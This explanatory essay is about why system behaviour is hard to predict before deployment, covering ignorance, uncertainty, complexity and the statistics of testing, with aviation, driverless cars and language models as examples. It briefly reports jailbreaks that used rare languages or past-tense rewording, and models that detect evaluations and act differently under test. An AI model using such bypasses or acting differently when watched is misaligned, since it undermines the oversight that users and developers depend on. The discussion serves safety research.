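# Ignorance, uncertainty and complexity as limits on predicting system behaviour before deployment

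## What it means to predict behaviour before deployment

Predicting a system's behaviour before deployment means using evidence its makers can gather beforehand to judge what it will do in real use, when they no longer choose its inputs. An aircraft maker must judge how flight software will respond in weather no test pilot has met, and an AI company must judge how a chatbot will answer people who have not yet written to it. These judgements can fail because nobody thought of the relevant possibility (ignorance), because people know the possibility but not how often it occurs (uncertainty), or because nobody can work out the behaviour even from a full description of the system (complexity).

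Makers can repair many mistakes after release, and for much software that is enough, but repair is not always possible. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, that nobody can recall an AI model once its developer has published it for download.

### Four things one may want to predict

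"Will it behave well?" runs together at least four questions:

1. A single action. What will the system do with this input, this time?
2. The rate of a known failure. In what share of uses will a failure that is already on somebody's list occur?
3. The worst case over a long period. Across all the uses in a year, say, how bad will the worst outcome be?
4. The absence of a whole class of behaviour. Is there any input at all that makes the system do something of this kind?

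How predictable a fair die is depends on the question. Nobody can predict the next throw, but the share of sixes in a hundred thousand throws will be very close to one in six, and a seven will never come up. The worst case is harder to predict because the longest run of sixes tends to grow with the number of throws, so a gambler who wants to know how bad a year could get first needs to know how often he will play.

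A program with a hidden bug is roughly the opposite. Anyone can find out what it does with a particular input by running it, and the result will be the same every time. But if nobody knows which input triggers the bug, or how often customers will send that input, nobody can predict the failure rate.

The same split appears in AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools and little human oversight. Developers usually report an agent's accuracy, the share of tasks it completes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of a hundred tasks, but the first fails the same ten tasks on every attempt, while the second has a one-in-ten chance of failing any task. Rabanser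 and colleagues measure the difference by running each task repeatedly to find its success rate p, then averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks. The first agent scores 1, because every p is either 0 or 1, and the second scores about 0.64.

Most people would rather have the consistent agent, since they can give the ten bad tasks to somebody else. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) generalises this idea with the term "validity envelope", meaning the conditions under which one can predict that a system will work. The envelope is the largest part of the system's range of situations in which performance meets a set minimum and prediction error stays within a set maximum. An unreliable system can be useful if its envelope is well mapped. But somebody has to do the mapping, and the tasks in real use are rarely the same hundred that the testers tried.

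Knowing the rate does not establish how bad the worst case could be either. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still get a good average. Aviation regulators look directly at the tail of the distribution, where the rare and extreme outcomes are. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration works to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

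For language models, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make the distinctions exact. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so each query has some probability of drawing out a given bad behaviour. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, define three quantities from these probabilities. The worst-query risk is the largest probability among n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds some threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n answers shows the behaviour:

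1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

These measures can differ greatly. If every query has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, even the worst query has only that small risk, and the behaviour frequency at a threshold of 1% is zero. Over ten million queries, though, the aggregate risk of at least one bad answer is above 99.99%.

Predicting that a system lacks a behaviour or ability is the most demanding kind of prediction, because a single counterexample refutes it. It is also the prediction people most want about dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues say that a model's performance depends heavily on the exact test questions and their wording, so failure at a dangerous task may only mean that nobody asked in the right way.

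### Designed and learned systems

A lift controller is a designed system. Engineers chose its parts and wrote each of its rules for a purpose, such as keeping the doors shut while the car moves. If the doors open anyway, an engineer can look for the faulty line of code or the broken switch. Designed systems still surprise their designers, because thousands of simple rules can interact in ways that nobody worked out.

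With a learned system, engineers write a procedure that finds the rules. In most current AI, this procedure trains a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The input is encoded as a list of numbers. Each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives, and the last layer produces the output. Training starts with more or less random weights. The training program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from its target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

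A language model is a neural network trained on text. It first learns to predict the next word of a passage, over billions or trillions of examples. The developer then trains it further on sample answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks approve of and penalises the rest. The public uses a larger system that combines the model with filters, web access and other tools.

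The program that trains a language model can be short. *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, trains and runs a small language model in a single file of 200 lines. Karpathy says the file contains the full algorithm and that "everything else is just efficiency." Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes a larger program by Karpathy, a complete ChatGPT-style system of around 8,000 lines. With about $100 of rented computing, it trains a model that can hold a conversation.

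A reader could understand all 200 lines of the training code and still have no idea how a model trained with it would answer a question about chest pain. The code determines how the weights change, but their final values also depend on the training text. Running the same file once on recipes and once on court judgments will produce two models with little in common.

Knowing the training text as well would be of limited help, because nobody can read trillions of words and infer the weights. The training target is also only a stand-in for what the developer wants. Bengio and colleagues note that training rewards a good guess at the next word, while the developer wants accurate and helpful answers, and these aims only partly overlap. Later safety training also leaves gaps. Researchers have bypassed a model's safeguards by writing in a language that was rare in its training data, or just by putting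 a harmful request into the past tense.

The developer has all the finished weights, and in that sense has a complete description of the model. Yet researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output, because the model spreads its information across billions of weights. They can always run the model and observe the output, which answers the question about a single action, one input at a time, but leaves the other three questions open.

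### Tests, distributions and specifications

Developers run many evaluations, which are tests to learn how an AI model behaves or what it can do. An evaluation may be a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a score), a red-teaming exercise in which people play the attacker, or a trial with a limited group of users.

The input distribution is the mix of situations that a system meets and how often it meets each one, such as the proportions of requests for homework help, computer code and medical advice. Distribution shift is a difference between the mix in testing and the mix in deployment. Sometimes it occurs because the world changes. Jones and colleagues write that data from a small public trial can reduce the shift but cannot deal with changes over time.

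Testers often create the shift on purpose. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that developers fill their evaluations with unusually difficult, severe or hostile prompts. This is a sensible way to find failures, but a poor way to estimate how often they occur. If a model fails on 5% of prompts written to break it, we can't directly infer what share of ordinary conversations will go wrong. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, add that the usual tests may cover too few kinds of use and that models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

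A test also needs a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, so that it is clear what counts as failure. "The doors stay shut while the car moves" is precise. But two reasonable people could disagree about whether the same answer broke the rule "The assistant gives no harmful advice." Williams and colleagues use another AI model as the grader when they count failures, and they acknowledge that its verdicts may be imperfect, so their rates strictly measure how often the grader's verdict was adverse.

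Suppose a company tests an assistant on one million conversations, then releases it, and people use it in ten billion. The assistant fails seriously in one conversation per hundred million, on average. Assume, generously, that the test conversations come from the same mix as the real ones, that the assistant behaves the same way under test, and that the graders never make mistakes.

The next conversation will almost certainly go well. A test of a million conversations will most likely contain no serious failure, so the company will not observe the true failure rate directly. That result is strong evidence about the next conversation, but it would be false to claim that the assistant never fails in this way. Over the whole period of use, the company should expect about a hundred serious failures, and this total is what matters if one of them could be a catastrophe.

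A large company could test a model on one million conversations, since Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million real ones from four releases of OpenAI's models. Most evaluations are far smaller, and Jones and colleagues put the typical one at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions of queries a day in deployment.

### The evaluation gap

Real tests have none of the advantages that the invented company has. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. They trace this gap to three limitations.

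Many benchmarks do not measure what they are meant to measure. For instance, a model can reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, and some models have been trained on data that includes the test questions. A model can also score well and still behave badly in use. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. No set of tests can cover every way a system might fail when people may use it for almost anything.

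Tests of ability often make a system look better than it is in real use, but safety tests can do the opposite. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use. A test that understates safety is less dangerous than one that overstates it, but it is still a bad predictor, and a company that trusts it may spend its effort on faults that its users never meet.

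Governments now rely on such tests too. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, eleven jurisdictions have set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies that test models, and a US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for the government to test the most advanced ones.

More testing of the same kind would only partly narrow the gap, because different limits call for different kinds of evidence. A larger sample reduces uncertainty about the rate of a failure that graders can recognise, but does much less to reveal a failure that nobody has thought to look for. A mathematical proof can address complexity by covering every input at once, but only for the behaviour defined in its specification. Controlled experiments and comparisons of forecasts with later behaviour show how far a prediction method can be trusted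 on systems like those it has already been tested on. Accident reports come only after the harm has occurred, but they often identify failures that nobody had considered.

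## Ignorance, uncertainty and complexity, and how to tell them apart

Someone who fails to predict what a system will do may not have thought of the possibility (ignorance), may have lacked the figures (uncertainty) or may have been unable to do the calculation (complexity). Uncertainty includes doubt about which of the identified outcomes will occur and about how often each one occurs. Complexity also includes cases in which the calculation is feasible but a tiny error in the starting figures would make the answer badly wrong.

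Economists, engineers and AI researchers all use some of these words, often for different things.

### Knight's risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits. If everybody could foresee the future, competition would bring prices down to costs and leave no profit. Ordinary chance cannot explain profit either, as Knight shows with an example borrowed from champagne making. Some bottles always burst, and nobody knows which ones will, but if a steady and known share bursts, the producer can add the loss to the price like any other cost. Fire insurance also turns uncertain losses into a regular cost, by pooling many building owners.

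Knight kept the word "risk" for cases like these, in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they don't know this, usually because the situation is too unlike any other. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works. The manufacturer may say he is 80% sure of success, but he has no table of similar decisions to base that number on. Knight admits that the difference is one of degree, because one can always find some loosely similar cases. The first release of a new kind of AI system is closer to uncertainty than to risk.

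Knight's manufacturer can at least name the possible outcomes. Knight mentions only in passing that some events are "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as bad judgement. Later readers disagree about how much of his theory concerns such events. Townsend and colleagues (2024) take his "true uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about which outcomes are possible, which would bring it close to ignorance.

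### Chance and lack of knowledge

Engineers usually divide uncertainty differently, into aleatoric (or aleatory) uncertainty, which is chance variation, and epistemic uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the words to the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. The usual test for telling them apart is whether further study would reduce the uncertainty.

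Both kinds of uncertainty are normally present at once. An engineer designing a tower cannot know, however much she studies, how hard the wind will blow on a given day in twenty years' time. She can use past records to estimate how often strong gusts occur, but the records are finite, so her model of the chance variation is itself imperfect knowledge, as Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that more data can improve the estimated distribution but cannot remove the variability.

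The engineers' division differs from Knight's because it depends on whether more information would remove the doubt, rather than on whether people know the frequencies. The champagne maker has almost no epistemic uncertainty about the share of bottles that will burst, but he still cannot tell whether the bottle in his hand will be one of them.

*Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter for physicists, warns that the two terms are ambiguous and that authors use them inconsistently. Physicists tend to use "epistemic" for doubts about the underlying physics, whereas machine-learning researchers usually mean doubt about a model's parameters after training, which more training data would reduce.

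### Possibilities that nobody listed

A possibility that nobody listed gets no share of the probability under either scheme. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, explains that such an omission does not widen the margin of error, which covers only what the analyst included. Fauriat retells an old story from philosophy about a turkey that is fed every morning. Each meal makes the turkey more confident of the next, so it is most confident just before it is killed for the holiday. Its statistics are sound, and more mornings of the same kind would not have helped.

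Fauriat calls this "ontological" uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether one has chosen the right variables and categories. A careful forecaster can reserve some probability for "something else", which is better than nothing but gives no guidance on what to look for.

Oehmen and Kwakkel (2022), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Ignorance in Engineering Systems Design*, extend Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty into a scale by adding ignorance. Under risk, we know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, we know only the outcomes. Under ignorance, we know neither the outcomes nor their probabilities. They use "ignorance" as a technical term that implies no blame.

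Oehmen and Kwakkel separate the levels because the way a project's managers can choose between plans depends on how much they know. If the managers know the probabilities, they can weigh each loss by its likelihood and choose the option with the best expected result. If they know only the outcomes, Oehmen and Kwakkel suggest writing scenarios and looking for a plan that does tolerably well in most of them. Another rule is to choose by regret, which means working out how far each plan falls short of the best possible plan in each scenario, then taking the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. They credit scenarios with leaving the oil company Shell better prepared than its competitors for the oil crisis of the 1970s.

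Nobody can write a scenario for something that has not occurred to anyone. Oehmen and Kwakkel's response to ignorance is resilience, the ability to keep critical functions going through unforeseen change. A hospital's backup generator is a simple example, since it works whether a flood, a thief or an animal cut the power. Resilience reduces the harm from a wrong prediction without making the prediction more accurate.

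Burton and McDermid (2023) distinguish similar levels of uncertainty in *Closing the gaps*, in the context of automated driving safety. Statistical uncertainty can be expressed in probabilities. Scenario uncertainty means that one can describe plausible situations but has no statistics for them. Ontological uncertainty is complete ignorance of some relevant aspect of the system, so that nobody knows the knowledge is missing.

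Burton and McDermid connect this last level to ISO 21448, a safety standard for cars that covers "triggering conditions", the situations that expose a weakness in a system. Poor light that interferes with a camera is a known triggering condition. Engineers who follow the standard search for unknown ones, deal with those they find, and then argue that the chance of meeting any that remain is acceptably low. But Burton and McDermid note that the standard gives no guidance on how to set a numerical threshold for an acceptable chance.

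### What counts as complexity

Oehmen and Kwakkel treat complexity as a separate perspective on engineering systems and leave it off their scale. Burton and McDermid define a complex system as one whose parts interact to produce behaviour that people would not predict just from knowing the parts and their interactions. They regard complexity as a source of both uncertainty and "semantic gaps", where people's intentions for a system are richer than their specification of it.

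Read literally, their definition covers two different problems. A chess program's next move may surprise its author because she cannot do the calculation in her head, even though the code and the position fully determine the move. But if the parts and their interactions do not determine the behaviour, something is missing from the description, and a faster computer would not supply it. Many examples from driving are of this second kind. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes a self-driving car in heavy traffic among human drivers and automated cars from other makers, which follow different norms. No manufacturer has a full description of that system. It is better to keep "complexity" for cases in which the description is complete but its consequences are hard to work out.

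The table gives the nearest equivalents between the various vocabularies and the three limits.

| Who uses the term | Term | Nearest of the three limits |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | Risk | Uncertainty, with well-known frequencies |
| Knight | Uncertainty | Uncertainty, with poorly known frequencies; on some readings also ignorance |
| Engineers and AI researchers | Aleatoric uncertainty | Uncertainty that remains when the frequencies are known |
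| Engineers and AI researchers | Epistemic uncertainty | Uncertainty that more knowledge would reduce; some authors also include ignorance |
| Oehmen and Kwakkel | Risk, uncertainty | Both are uncertainty |
| Oehmen and Kwakkel | Ignorance | Ignorance |
| Burton and McDermid | Statistical and scenario uncertainty | Both are uncertainty |
| Burton and McDermid; Fauriat | Ontological uncertainty | Ignorance |
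| Burton and McDermid | Complex system | Complexity, but also some incomplete descriptions |

### Three questions

Definitions do not tell an engineer which limit she has run into. Three questions usually will:

1. Could the outcome have been named in advance? If not, the limit is ignorance.
2. Would more data of the same kind shrink the error? If so, the limit is uncertainty, and further testing can reduce it.
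3. Would unlimited computing, applied to the existing description, remove the error? If so, the limit is complexity.

If somebody could have named the outcome as a possibility beforehand, but neither more data nor more computing would help predict it, the remaining explanation is chance, or at least something that will look like chance until a different kind of information becomes available.

The naming question is easy to misuse after the event, when almost anything looks obvious. A fair test is whether somebody had written the possibility down beforehand. If another company had it on its list, the ignorance was local, and asking that company might have removed it. The possibility also has to be named specifically enough for a tester to look for it. "The software might do something bad" covers every failure, so it doesn't tell a tester what to look for.

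The words "of the same kind" matter in the data question. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classification, explains that more examples of the same kind do not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but that measuring additional features can. Suppose a doctor predicts heart attacks from age and weight. Data from more patients will give her better rates for each combination of age and weight, until the improvement stops. If she also measures blood pressure, some of what looked like chance will turn out to be predictable.

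The question about unlimited computing is a thought experiment about whether what we already know determines the answer. Even if it does, we may not be able to work the answer out, because the calculation may take longer than the age of the universe, and for some questions about programs no general method of calculation exists.

The answer to more than one of these questions can be yes. A neural network's weights and input together determine its output, so unlimited computing could in principle give the exact failure rate over any stated set of inputs. Running the network on a sample of those inputs gives an approximate rate with far less computing, so testing can replace a calculation that nobody can do. But this works only for estimating a rate, and cannot show that no input causes the failure.

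### Four cases

Suppose a loaded die lands on six a quarter of the time, and the players do not know this. The possible outcomes are easy to name, since the die has six faces. More throws shrink the error in the players' estimate of how often it lands on six. After 60 throws, the share of sixes will typically be within about 11 percentage points of the true figure, which is not enough to tell this die reliably from a fair one. After 6,000 throws, it will typically be within about one point, and the loading will be obvious.

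A player who knows for certain that the die lands on six a quarter of the time will still lose, on average, three out of four bets on a six. Seeing more throws won't help him predict the next one, and neither will a computer if it is given only that rate. The same die therefore involves both kinds of uncertainty, and which kind applies depends on whether the question is about the rate or a single throw.

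A **double pendulum** is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Its laws of motion and possible positions are known in advance, but when it swings hard its path is erratic. Measuring the starting angles more carefully reduces the error, but the benefit is limited. Caprara and Vulpiani (2016), in *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics*, explain that small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially, so each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the useful forecast by only the same amount of time.

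Whether unlimited computing would help depends on how precisely the starting angles are known. A perfect computer could follow the motion indefinitely if it had the exact angles. If they were measured only to a tenth of a degree, it would perfectly calculate the motion of a pendulum released from slightly different angles. The case still belongs under complexity because the difficulty comes from how this system amplifies the measurement error, which would do little harm to the forecast for a single pendulum.

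A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the program that runs it then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Every possible draw is on a fixed list of perhaps 100,000 words and word fragments. The model computes the probabilities for a given text directly, so collecting more data to estimate them would be pointless.

The draw is chance to the person typing, but in most systems the program gets its random numbers from a formula that starts from a number called the seed. A developer who has recorded the seed can run the program again and get the same word, if the hardware does the arithmetic in exactly the same way. Whether the draw counts as chance therefore depends on how fully the observer can describe the system.

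Whole answers are harder to consider in advance. An answer of 500 such pieces is one of about 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences. People have considered an answer that gives a patient a fatal dose only if they have thought of dosage errors as a kind of failure and have some way to recognise one, even though that answer, like every other, is trivially on the list of possible sequences.

Rueß and Burton mention that manhole covers can produce false radar reflections. Engineers who build an automatic braking system before anyone has noticed this are limited by ignorance, because the failure is on no checklist. More test driving on the same roads will not reveal it if those roads have no manhole covers. If they do have some, the car may brake for no reason, and the engineers can add the failure to their list. It is then a matter of uncertainty, and they can count how often it happens.

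If the engineers' simulator included metal manhole covers and the physics of radar, a large enough search could have found the false reflection. In that case, the engineers already had the information they needed and had only failed to work out what followed from it. If the simulated roads were plain asphalt, no amount of computing would have found the reflection, because the simulator contained no manhole covers to cause it.

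### Are the three limits really one?

In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything, and could calculate without limit. Nothing would be uncertain to such an intellect. On this view, "chance" is only a word for what people do not know, and ignorance, uncertainty and complexity are all the same lack of knowledge.

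Knight acknowledged this. He wrote that if nature follows laws, then dice made alike and thrown alike will fall alike, and people exactly alike in identical circumstances would all die at the same moment. He answered that when we toss a coin, we know there is no reason to expect heads, rather than merely not knowing of one, and that long runs of tosses confirm this. That is not a strong argument, because a fully determined process can produce equally steady frequencies. Caprara and Vulpiani describe chaotic systems whose long-run distribution is the same under almost any assumption about their starting state.

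Modern physics may offer a better reply to Laplace, since quantum mechanics treats some events as inherently random. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty that is irreducible only within a chosen model from uncertainty built into the underlying theory. But few engineering problems depend on this distinction, and Laplace could be entirely right that our uncertainty about dice and braking systems is due to ignorance.

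To make his imagined intellect able to predict everything, Laplace had to give it three separate things, which were a complete inventory of the world, exact measurements and unlimited powers of calculation. A computer can help someone who lacks only the calculating power, but someone who lacks the inventory has to observe the world. Caprara and Vulpiani likewise insist that determinism concerns how nature behaves, whereas predictability concerns what people can compute. People may therefore fail to predict even a fully determined world, for several different reasons.

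A more technical objection is that the line between chance and lack of knowledge depends on the modeller as well as on the thing modelled. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, observe that engineers call an uncertainty epistemic if they think more data or a better model could reduce it, and aleatory if they do not. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters* makes the same point with a coin toss. Most models treat the toss as random, but a model that includes the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance.

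The choice can affect how a building is designed. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter by a US panel on earthquake hazards, compares two ways to model a region. One treats earthquakes as random events scattered evenly over an area. The other assumes a number of faults whose positions and condition are poorly known. Both give about the same average hazard and the same total uncertainty, but the fault model classes far more of that uncertainty as epistemic. Some engineers design for the median of the possible hazard estimates rather than the mean, and the median changes with this classification. Their designs could therefore depend on a modelling choice that the panel calls "essentially arbitrary".

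This is a good argument against taking the split from a model and treating it as a fact about the ground. The distinction is still useful, though, because it often changes what one should do next.

Suppose two companies each put the chance that their assistant will fail in the next conversation at 1%. One has measured this rate over an enormous sample. The other has a new model that fails in either 0.1% or 10% of conversations, and considers the lower rate ten times as likely. The two cases are the same for a bet on the next conversation. But over a thousand conversations, the first company should expect about ten failures, while the second should expect either about one or about a hundred.

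The two companies should also spend their money differently. The company with the measured rate would learn almost nothing from another hundred test conversations, so it should change the product or add safeguards. For the company with the new model, a hundred conversations would almost settle whether the model fails 10% of the time, since a model with that failure rate has less than one chance in 30,000 of getting through them all without a failure. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) applies similar reasoning to structures under random loads. It treats calculating a result's sensitivity to the load's chance variation as pointless, and concentrates on the quantities that further study could determine more precisely.

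The National Academies earthquake panel uses a coin flip to show that a bet need not depend on whether uncertainty comes from chance or missing knowledge. A rational person should bet the same way before the flip, when the uncertainty is all chance, and after it, when the coin has landed but a hand still covers it. The distinction does matter when deciding whether to seek more information, because paying somebody to lift the hand makes sense only after the flip. The panel also says that decisions should take account of how far an estimate might change in future. If the estimated hazard rises after a building is finished, the owner may face a large bill for strengthening it, but if it falls, the owner gains little.

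The same test justifies distinguishing ignorance from complexity. A team that has missed a whole kind of failure should bring in people who think differently, or try the system in unfamiliar conditions. A team that has a full description of the system but cannot work out its consequences should look for a better algorithm or a simpler design. Laplace would be right to call both teams short of knowledge, but neither could choose a remedy from that description alone.

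### Mixed cases

Real failures often involve several limits at once. A situation may be overlooked because it arises only through a chain of interactions too long for anyone to work out. Even chance and lack of knowledge may be hard to tell apart in large learned models. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on models that detect the limits of their knowledge, cites two studies from 2024 that question whether a clean separation is possible. In such cases the three questions are more useful when asked about parts of the problem than about the whole. For the braking system, one might ask them separately about the radar, the software and the behaviour of other drivers.

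A system that reacts to being tested does not fit neatly into any of the three categories. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly during it. This possibility was easy to name, but a thousand more laboratory tests would only have increased confidence in the false result, because the testing itself caused the error. When more tests don't help, that would normally suggest chance, but the software's behaviour was not random. Unlimited computing would have exposed the cheating only if the description of the car included its software, which the regulators did not have.

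An AI model with evaluation awareness may respond differently to the developer's inputs than to those of real users, even though she has full access to the model. Better computing would help only if she also knew what real users would send, in enough detail that the model could not tell the difference. All three questions assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is examining it. Where that assumption fails, the useful next step is to make the test harder to recognise or to measure the system in use.

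## Statistical theory: what a finite number of tests can show

Of the three limits, testing most directly addresses uncertainty about how often a known failure occurs, and we can use statistics to calculate how many tests are enough. The theory is simplest if the system behaves the same way in testing as in use and somebody can always recognise the failure. Even under these generous assumptions, rare failures require a discouragingly large number of tests.

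### When every test passes

Suppose a failure has probability p in each test, and the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances in the next. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so n tests in a row all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run would be a remarkable coincidence. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

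(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The company that tested its assistant on a million conversations and saw no serious failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below three in a million. The true rate in that example was one in a hundred million, so the claim is correct but not very useful. Over ten billion conversations, a rate of three in a million would produce 30,000 serious failures, but the company should expect about a hundred. The test had only about a 1% chance of producing even one.

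Lowering the bound to one in a hundred million would take 300 million conversations without a failure. An assistant whose true failure rate equals that bound would have only a 5% chance of passing this test. To have a 95% chance, its failure rate would need to be nearly 60 times lower than the bound.

The calculation still works after a single failure, which raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. But the company will want to fix the fault, and the fixed system will differ from the one it tested.

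### One failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that the US Federal Aviation Administration's strict target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met the target would still have about a 10% chance of causing one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

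By the 3/n rule, showing that one system meets the target would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on a single aircraft. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive equipment.

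Software does not wear out, so, as Butler and Finelli explain, its failure rate reflects only how often it receives an input from its environment that it handles incorrectly.

They also examine two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 as the experimenters removed its first few bugs. If that trend continued, the experimenters would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard for flight. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before.

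Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They add that most models used for such estimates assume that repairs work. A bad repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed, and testing can rule this out only if the repaired program is run for a long time.

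The other way to get around the limits of testing is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Engineers rely on this calculation for hardware, where separate parts tend to break for different reasons. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

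Testers also cannot establish that the versions in a very reliable system fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who concluded from this that the failures were independent would estimate a system failure rate hundreds of times lower than the true one.

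These results depend heavily on how many inputs a system handles. A flight controller processes at least ten a second, so it has to be right many times in one flight. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same standard, if each test took a tenth of a second. They exclude such systems as too slow to count as real-time control. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, gives such exceptions more weight. He argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard that doesn't require them to try.

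A language model falls somewhere in between. Its developer can run thousands of copies at once, which a maker of flight computers cannot do, and so could conceivably run hundreds of millions of test conversations. But with billions of uses a day, even a very small failure rate matters.

### Driverless cars, before and after release

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

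Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years of driving by the same hundred cars. A 5% difference would require 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety before release by test driving alone.

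*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two car-industry groups used a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection matters most for a fleet much safer than human drivers, because it would have very few deaths to count. It does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated with the exact formula above.

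Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the 275 million required. But that requirement applies only to a fleet with no deaths. With one death it rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 580 million. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, and says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison.

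The evidence is already strong for less severe crashes. Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody over the same distance on the same kinds of street, while its cars had about three. Its cars also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a real difference can be detected in far fewer miles. The large size of the difference also reduces the number of miles needed.

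These are the operator's own figures, but other researchers can check them against the crash reports it must file with the US government. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered the first 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, did its own study. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

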